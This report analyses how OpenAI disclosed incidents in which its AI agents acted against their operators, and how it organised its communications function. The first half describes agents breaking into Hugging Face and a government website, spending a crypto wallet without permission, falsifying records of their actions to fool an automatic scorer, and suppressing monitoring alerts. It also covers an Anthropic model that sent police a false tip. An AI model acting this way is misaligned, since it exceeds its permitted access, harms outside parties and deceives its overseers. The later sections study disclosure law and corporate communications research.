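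In mid-October OpenAI added four more incidents to its disclosure page, bringing the total to 19. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that all four dated from June and that OpenAI had rated two of them "critical". In one of the critical incidents, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI did not name the website, so it is uncertain whether this was one of the Australian cases. In another of the four, on 26 June, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered this in September.

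OpenAI took months to find most of the incidents, and then about two to eleven weeks to publish those it had found in August or September. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, but a communications chief could shorten only the second, and OpenAI probably spent some of that time checking the facts and warning the owners of the systems. Both delays seem to have become shorter, as the latest incident on the page happened on 6 October and was public by 16 October.

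### California's case and OpenAI's reply

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

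Part of the case concerns disclosure. Bonta wrote that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown "due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also called its safety promises deceptive. The state refers to "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026), about four times the number on OpenAI's page a month earlier. The two figures may count different things, since OpenAI had separately mentioned dozens of third-party cases, but the gap gives the public a reason to ask what the page leaves out.

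A coalition of 15 states had also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The office wrongly said that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI had been testing it internally, and had said in July that it never intended to release it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, and pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. In August the company had called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and written that it "should never have occurred".

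The reply is partly convincing. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, not only at OpenAI. OpenAI also published information it could have kept private, including its own staff's mistakes. Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Bonta cited its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Lawyers at other AI companies may conclude that such disclosures increase their legal risk.

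But Pusateri answered the charge of secrecy better than the charge of carelessness. OpenAI admitted in August that the monitoring it already used on many other projects was not running on the evaluations that led to the break-in. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The main fault was in how OpenAI ran its tests, which even a perfect statement on 21 July would not have changed.

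OpenAI had more control over what it could say than in the Pentagon and Musk disputes. No judge or government customer is known to have stopped it from publishing. Its own lawyers probably set the main limits. Outside counsel took part in the response, and OpenAI hired experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist those lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way to keep some findings confidential if someone sues. OpenAI also had to avoid revealing weaknesses that other attackers could use before the software's makers had fixed them. That is a good reason to withhold technical details for a few weeks, but it doesn't justify leaving out the dates of earlier warnings.

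### What the law requires

Some disclosures are not a matter of choice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

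1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
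4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments news site. New York modelled its law closely on California's, so the same events would probably count.

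Nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of OpenAI's incidents, so only the fourth kind seems relevant. The Hugging Face case may well qualify. METR found that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsification. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not apply. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which a lawyer could argue is different from deceiving the developer. OpenAI would have a harder time arguing that the event showed no greater catastrophic risk, since it called the event a warning shot about loss of control.

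The following table applies both deadlines to the main events, as if the New York law had already been in force.

| Event | When OpenAI knew | Would it count? | 15-day deadline | 72-hour deadline | When OpenAI went public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 20 July | Quite possibly | 4 August | 23 July | 21 July |
| Second escape | 20 September | Doubtful, unless the model deceived OpenAI | 5 October | 23 September | By 26 September |
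| Three of the four June incidents disclosed in October | August or September | Probably not | 15 October at the latest | 3 October at the latest | By 16 October |

OpenAI published its statement on the break-in within both deadlines, but a blog post is not a report to the state, and it is unclear whether OpenAI filed one. It is also debatable when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. If it did so on 5 July, when staff found the agents' administrator-level access, the New York deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. An earlier report would not have stopped the agents by itself, but it might have led someone outside the company to ask why the tests had resumed. But at that point OpenAI probably did not have enough evidence of deception to trigger the duty to report.

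OpenAI probably made its October disclosures voluntarily. Unauthorised downloads from a government website and spending from someone else's wallet are serious for the people affected, but they fall far below the laws' thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The laws therefore leave much of the decision to disclose such incidents to the companies. Other rules may have required OpenAI to notify the owners of the systems, especially in Australia.

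California keeps the reports companies file under SB 53 confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, so a company could meet every deadline without telling its customers anything. But the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The phrase "to date" in OpenAI's July update was therefore accurate and had some legal value.

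### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic had similar incidents in the same months, so comparing the two companies gives a rough test of whether OpenAI's vacancy explains its delays. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. It judged the models' behaviour reckless and found no attempt to hide it.

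On 9 October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In July one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

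Anthropic made Sasha de Marigny its chief communications officer in 2025, though it is unconfirmed whether she still held the post in the summer of 2026. If Forlini is right, Chris Lehane was leading communications at OpenAI alongside his other work.

If de Marigny was still in charge, a company with a permanent communications chief was also months late in telling outsiders what its model had done. Both companies had trouble finding the incidents because their models were acting faster and more often than staff could check. That explains the long delays better than an empty communications post does.

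The comparison is less useful for judging what each company said once it knew. None of Anthropic's four cases involved hundreds of agents coordinating an attack over several days, so it had less to explain. It also made its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI's, when the public already knew that such things could happen. OpenAI had to write its July statement in a day, without a recent example to follow. A permanent communications chief might have included the earlier warnings in that statement, or at least asked the security team whether there had been any. The answer would have depended on whether anyone asked the few people who had seen the message board in May.

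## Where a communications chief sits in a company, and what difference it makes

Bill Margaritis, who ran communications at FedEx for 15 years, told Fortune in September that an experienced CCO should sit with the rest of management, assess risks and help leaders see trouble coming. He called the role an "early warning system for the enterprise". Umoh, who quoted him, argued that a CCO's place in the hierarchy determines their influence while leaders are making decisions.

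This kind of warning system works only if the CCO hears about problems and can take them to someone who can act. A high rank helps mostly with the second, so it would probably have made little difference before the Hugging Face break-in, when early warnings did not reach the OpenAI leaders who needed them.

Neill (2015), in *Beyond the c-suite*, also doubted that a seat among the top executives is enough. She interviewed 30 senior executives at four US companies about the role communications staff played in eight strategic issues. She concluded that the usual focus on top executives is "too narrow", because such issues also come up within divisions and in committees.

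### The choice of superior

A company that puts communications under marketing has one executive in charge of what it tells customers and the press. *Reputational risk*, an article from IPRA, an international association of public relations professionals, gives the example of 2020, when many brands had to decide what to say about racial justice and could benefit from both teams working on it. But it also recommends that one side play devil's advocate, and says the communications officer is usually the best person to do it. That is harder when the communications officer reports to the marketing chief, whose job is to help sell the product, because an officer who wants to announce a fault in the product is proposing something that may reduce sales.

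A company that expects lawsuits or a share sale has reason to put communications under its lawyers, who can check that public statements agree with what the company tells courts and regulators. This usually slows its public statements. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that disclose their own violations, describes a long-standing tension between lawyers and crisis teams. Communications specialists recommend quick and full disclosure, and governments encourage companies to report their own misdeeds, but companies hesitate because they fear that what a spokesperson says will have legal consequences.

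Communications fits better under public affairs if the company's main critics are in government. Its staff already know the officials who will read a statement about an accident, and the company is less likely to tell regulators one thing and reporters another. But an executive who spends the week negotiating over a bill may judge every announcement by its effect on the bill. Customers and employees, who have different questions, could get less attention.

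Communications professionals tend to prefer to report directly to the chief executive. The Conference Board's *Organizing Your Corporate Communications Team to Harness Your Newfound Power*, which draws on a conversation with Jim O'Leary of the public relations agency Edelman, argues that a CCO is most useful with an independent view across the whole company. Speed is another argument for reporting directly. Assaël Adary, quoted in MediaConnect's *What consideration for the communications function within companies?* (2025), said that companies have to handle some issues within 24 to 48 hours, and sometimes within minutes. That leaves little time to pass a question up through a marketing department.

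The drawback is that the CCO depends on one person, the chief executive, and may be slow to give them bad news or end up protecting their image at the company's expense. The chief executive also needs time for another direct report and has to know what is going on.

### How large companies arrange it

The most detailed recent figures come from Korn Ferry, a consulting firm that recruits communications chiefs. In August and September 2025 it surveyed the most senior communications executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. Korn Ferry (2025) reported that 47% answered to the chief executive, up from 40% in 2023. About half sat on the executive committee, with a share of 56% in consumer businesses and 36% in industrial ones.

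Axios' *CCOs gain power and pay as companies navigate AI and political turmoil* (2025) described the change in reporting lines as a 17% increase, which is correct as a ratio, but the share rose by only seven percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, because the surveys were small. Communications executives from 78 companies took part in 2025, and the 2023 survey had 82 participants, according to PRWeek's *CCOs are growing in importance and upping their pay*. The gap would have to be about 15 points to rule chance out with reasonable confidence. Korn Ferry's *Chief Communications Officers Grow Influence, Responsibilities, and Team Size* (2023) gave a figure of 37% for 2014–15, so the share has also risen over the longer term, but by only ten points in a decade.

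Other counts give very different results. Institute for Real Growth's *The Expanding Role of the CCO* put the share of communications chiefs who report to the chief executive at 80%. In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Public Relations checked executives' job titles and duties on the websites and LinkedIn pages of the 100 largest listed companies, according to PRmoment's *Half of FTSE 100 management teams lack comms expert despite looming recession*. Just over half of the companies had a communications or corporate affairs expert on the executive team, while 80 had someone from human resources.

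| Source | Companies | Method | CCO reports to chief executive | Communications on executive team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korn Ferry, 2014–15 | Fortune 500 | Survey of CCOs | 37% | Not given |
| Korn Ferry, 2023 | Fortune 500 (82 participants) | Survey of CCOs | 40% | Not given |
| Korn Ferry, 2025 | Fortune 500 (78 companies) | Survey of CCOs | 47% | 51% |
| Institute for Real Growth | Not given | Study of CCOs | 80% | 67% |
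| PRmoment | FTSE 100, Britain | Check of websites and LinkedIn | Not given | 52% |
| MediaConnect, 2025 | CAC 40, France | Count of committee members | Not given | 78% (31 of 40) |

The differences may partly reflect national habits, but they probably also depend a good deal on who responded. Fewer than one in six Fortune 500 companies answered Korn Ferry's 2025 survey, and CCOs with important jobs may have been more willing to take part. Communications executives also have an interest in seeming important, as do the organisations that study them. Korn Ferry earns money by filling their posts, and the Arthur W. Page Society, a professional body for senior communicators, says in *The New CCO* (2016) that its mission is to "strengthen the enterprise leadership role" of the CCO.

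The problem is worse when the question calls for an opinion. In The Conference Board's *Survey* (2026), 54% of CCOs thought their chief executive saw communications as having a growing impact on the business, down from 69% in March 2025. These are CCOs' guesses about their bosses' views, and a survey of the bosses might have had different results.

EUPRERA's *European Communication Monitor 2026/27 Report now available!* describes interviews with 30 CCOs chosen at random from Europe's 300 largest companies. This is a better way to learn how CCOs work than letting the most confident ones select themselves, but 30 people are too few for precise percentages.

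CCOs' duties vary, as well as their rank. About nine in ten of the CCOs in Korn Ferry's 2025 survey ran media relations, internal communications and crisis management, Axios reported. Only 26% ran marketing, 18% public policy and 3% investor relations. Korn Ferry found that companies were separating communications from marketing, legal affairs and human resources. By that measure, putting the CCO under marketing, as OpenAI considered doing, would be less common.

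Denise Dahlhoff of The Conference Board said in PRSA's *Communicators Rocket to C-suite With Bigger Responsibilities, Paychecks* (2026) that chief communications officers used to ask for a place among the top executives, and that many who now have one feel overwhelmed.

### What executive posts do for a company

There seems to be no study that compares companies to find out whether a CCO's presence or rank makes a difference. The nearest evidence is about chief marketing officers, and it is indirect because their main job is to win customers.

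In 2008 Nath and Mahajan published a study of 167 companies, covering 2000 to 2004. They found that having a marketing chief in top management had no effect on a company's performance. The result alarmed marketers, and one commentator advised marketing chiefs to "hide this publication".

Germann, Ebbes and Grewal reached a different conclusion in *The Chief Marketing Officer Matters!* (2015), using data on up to 155 companies over 12 years. Their main measure was Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A high ratio means investors expect the company to do more with those assets. Companies with a marketing chief had a Tobin's q about 15% higher, on average, than companies without one.

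A simple comparison would have shown a much larger but misleading gap, because companies choose whether to have a marketing chief for reasons that also affect their value. A firm with a strong culture or good prospects may be more likely to create the post, and would have done well anyway. Ideally, researchers would give the post to a randomly chosen half of the companies and follow both halves for several years. Germann and colleagues called this impractical, so they tried several statistical methods instead.

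One method was to compare each company with itself over time. About 63% of the companies had a marketing chief in some years and not in others, and Tobin's q was an estimated 0.18 higher in the years with one. This comparison removes the effect of anything about a company that stays the same, but not of things that change, such as a promising new product that leads the company to hire a marketing chief.

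Another method predicted whether a company would have a marketing chief from the number of similar companies that had one. It gave a much larger increase, 0.77, but this estimate is reliable only if similar companies' choices affect a firm's value solely through its own decision to have the post. That is hard to verify, since a whole industry may hire marketing chiefs when its prospects improve.

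Nath and Mahajan's method, which compares companies' averages over the whole period, gave an estimate of 0.24 with the larger sample. That is close to some of the other estimates, but the margin of error was too wide to exclude zero. Their null result may therefore have reflected the method's imprecision more than a lack of benefit from having a marketing chief. The evidence favours some benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

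A similar study of communications chiefs would be even harder to interpret, because companies are likely to appoint or promote a CCO when they are in trouble or expect to be. Companies with powerful CCOs could therefore look worse than the rest even if every CCO was doing a good job. The marketing study also recorded only whether a company had a marketing chief in a given year, so it did not separate companies that had abolished the post from those that were trying to fill it, as OpenAI was.

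Research on temporary leaders is closer to OpenAI's situation, although it is about chief executives. *The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance* (Ballinger and Marcel, 2010) found that US companies performed worse while an interim chief executive was in charge. The effect depended on whether the interim also chaired the board.

A later study, *The impact of CEO turnover on firm performance around interim successions* (Intintoli, Zhang and Davidson, 2014), found poor performance only at companies whose previous chief executive had left voluntarily. Their operating results suffered, but their share prices did not do significantly worse. Voluntary departures accounted for roughly a quarter of interim appointments. These companies may have been unusual to begin with, since a chief executive who plans to leave normally gives the board time to find a successor.

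*The Selection of an Interim CEO*, which examined 375 successions between 1998 and 2005, found that boards were more likely to choose an interim leader under certain conditions. If those conditions also hurt performance, the interim leader may get blamed for problems that began before the appointment.

Waiting can have benefits too. *Interim CEO Successions* compared permanent chief executives who followed an interim with those who took over directly, using large US companies between 2002 and 2016. Those who followed an interim generally did worse, but the difference was smaller where boards found it hard to get and assess the information they needed to choose well. That slightly supports OpenAI's statement that it did not want to rush its search. But a chief executive affects far more of a company than a CCO does, and an interim CCO is less disruptive than an interim chief executive.

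### Companies that break their own bad news

The evidence is better on whether a company should reveal bad news before someone else does, which is one of the most important things a CCO advises on. Lawyers and psychologists call revealing it first "stealing thunder". In early experiments with mock trials, jurors found a defendant more credible if the defence revealed damaging evidence before the prosecution did.

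Fennis and Stroebe (*Softening the Blow*, 2013) tested the idea on companies in three experiments at Dutch universities. In the first, 65 students read a newspaper article about AescuMed, a fictitious maker of a cholesterol drug that could cause headaches. Half read that the company had called a press conference to announce the side effect. The others read the same facts, except that an outside agency had discovered and revealed them. At the end, the students could order a free CD-ROM with a health check from AescuMed. Of those who had read that the company came forward, 59% ordered it, compared with 13% of the others.

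That is a very large difference, but it comes from a small group, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 65 percentage points. The disc was also free to order.

The second experiment asked 71 students about a real paint and chemicals company that had supposedly spilled waste into the Rhine. The students also read older news items that gave the company either a good or a bad record. When the record was bad, average trust on a five-point scale was 2.83 if the company had revealed the spill itself and 2.31 if an environmental group had. When the record was good, the averages were almost identical, at 2.77 and 2.78. A third experiment, with 74 students and an insurer that had wrongly rejected claims, also found that self-disclosure helped only a company with a poor reputation.

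Fennis and Stroebe offered two explanations. People expect companies to protect themselves, so a company that speaks against its own interest seems more honest. And when an outsider reveals the news, readers may suspect the company was hiding it and conclude that it is serious. Both effects should be stronger for a company people already distrust.

Newer and larger experiments found a smaller effect. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) combined six experiments on 1,573 Canadian and Spanish students. The wrongdoer was a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient. Coming forward increased trust with an effect size of 0.13, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. The effects on credibility and perceived expertise were smaller,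 at 0.09 and 0.08.

Trust rose further if the wrongdoer explained why he had confessed or how he had found the problem, but giving both explanations was no better than giving one. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues warned that an unflattering explanation may not help, for instance if the wrongdoer found the problem by luck because nobody was making regular safety checks. The wrongdoers they studied were individuals, and readers may be less forgiving of a company.

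The tactic also has limits when people recognise it. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found it effective when readers were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and other cultures and concluded that the tactic may not work the same way everywhere.

In these experiments, the company's version and the outsider's version contained the same facts. A real company that speaks first can leave out facts that reporters may find later. Participants also read one short text and gave their opinion straight away, without weeks of further news.

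Product recalls provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers measure how much a company's share price moves when a recall is announced, beyond what the rest of the market would predict. *The financial impact of product recall announcements in China* (Zhao, Li and Flynn, 2012) found that shares fell further when companies waited for complaints or official pressure than when they acted first. The sample included only eight carmakers.

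American results are mixed. Zhao and colleagues recount that Davidson and Worrell found in 1992 that government-ordered recalls cost shareholders more than voluntary ones, but Rupp did not find this in 2001. In 2009 Chen and co-authors found that shares fell further after early, voluntary recalls. They thought investors took an early recall as a sign that the company expected large losses. Such a recall may worry shareholders even if customers admire the company for admitting a fault.

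### A company in OpenAI's position

The experiments suggest that OpenAI should usually reveal its own incidents first and explain how it found them, and that it can expect a modest gain in trust from doing so. The gain should be larger if people already distrust the company. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had many critics but ChatGPT was still very popular, so OpenAI doesn't closely match either the good or the bad company in the Dutch experiments.

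It could also be awkward for the company to explain how it found an incident. In the Hugging Face case, an honest explanation had to include the warnings staff had missed. The experiments give a reason to expect less benefit from such an explanation, but no reason to leave it out, since an outsider might reveal the same facts later.

They also tested only one confession at a time. By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on its disclosure page. Readers might see each new entry as routine honesty, or they might forget who disclosed the incidents and remember only that there were many. None of these studies shows which is more likely. The recall studies also suggest a problem for a company preparing an IPO, because investors may react badly to an announcement that reassures users.

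The experiments measured whether people trusted a wrongdoer, and the studies of executive posts measured business performance. None of them measured whether a company was quicker to inform the people it had harmed, or whether those people could rely on what it told them. A company could gain trust by promptly admitting minor faults while keeping quiet about serious ones.

OpenAI spent months considering whom its communications chief should report to, but research offers almost no evidence on how that choice affects results. The surveys allow only a comparison with other companies. Hazelbaker will report to the president, and 53% of the CCOs in Korn Ferry's 2025 survey also reported to someone other than the chief executive.
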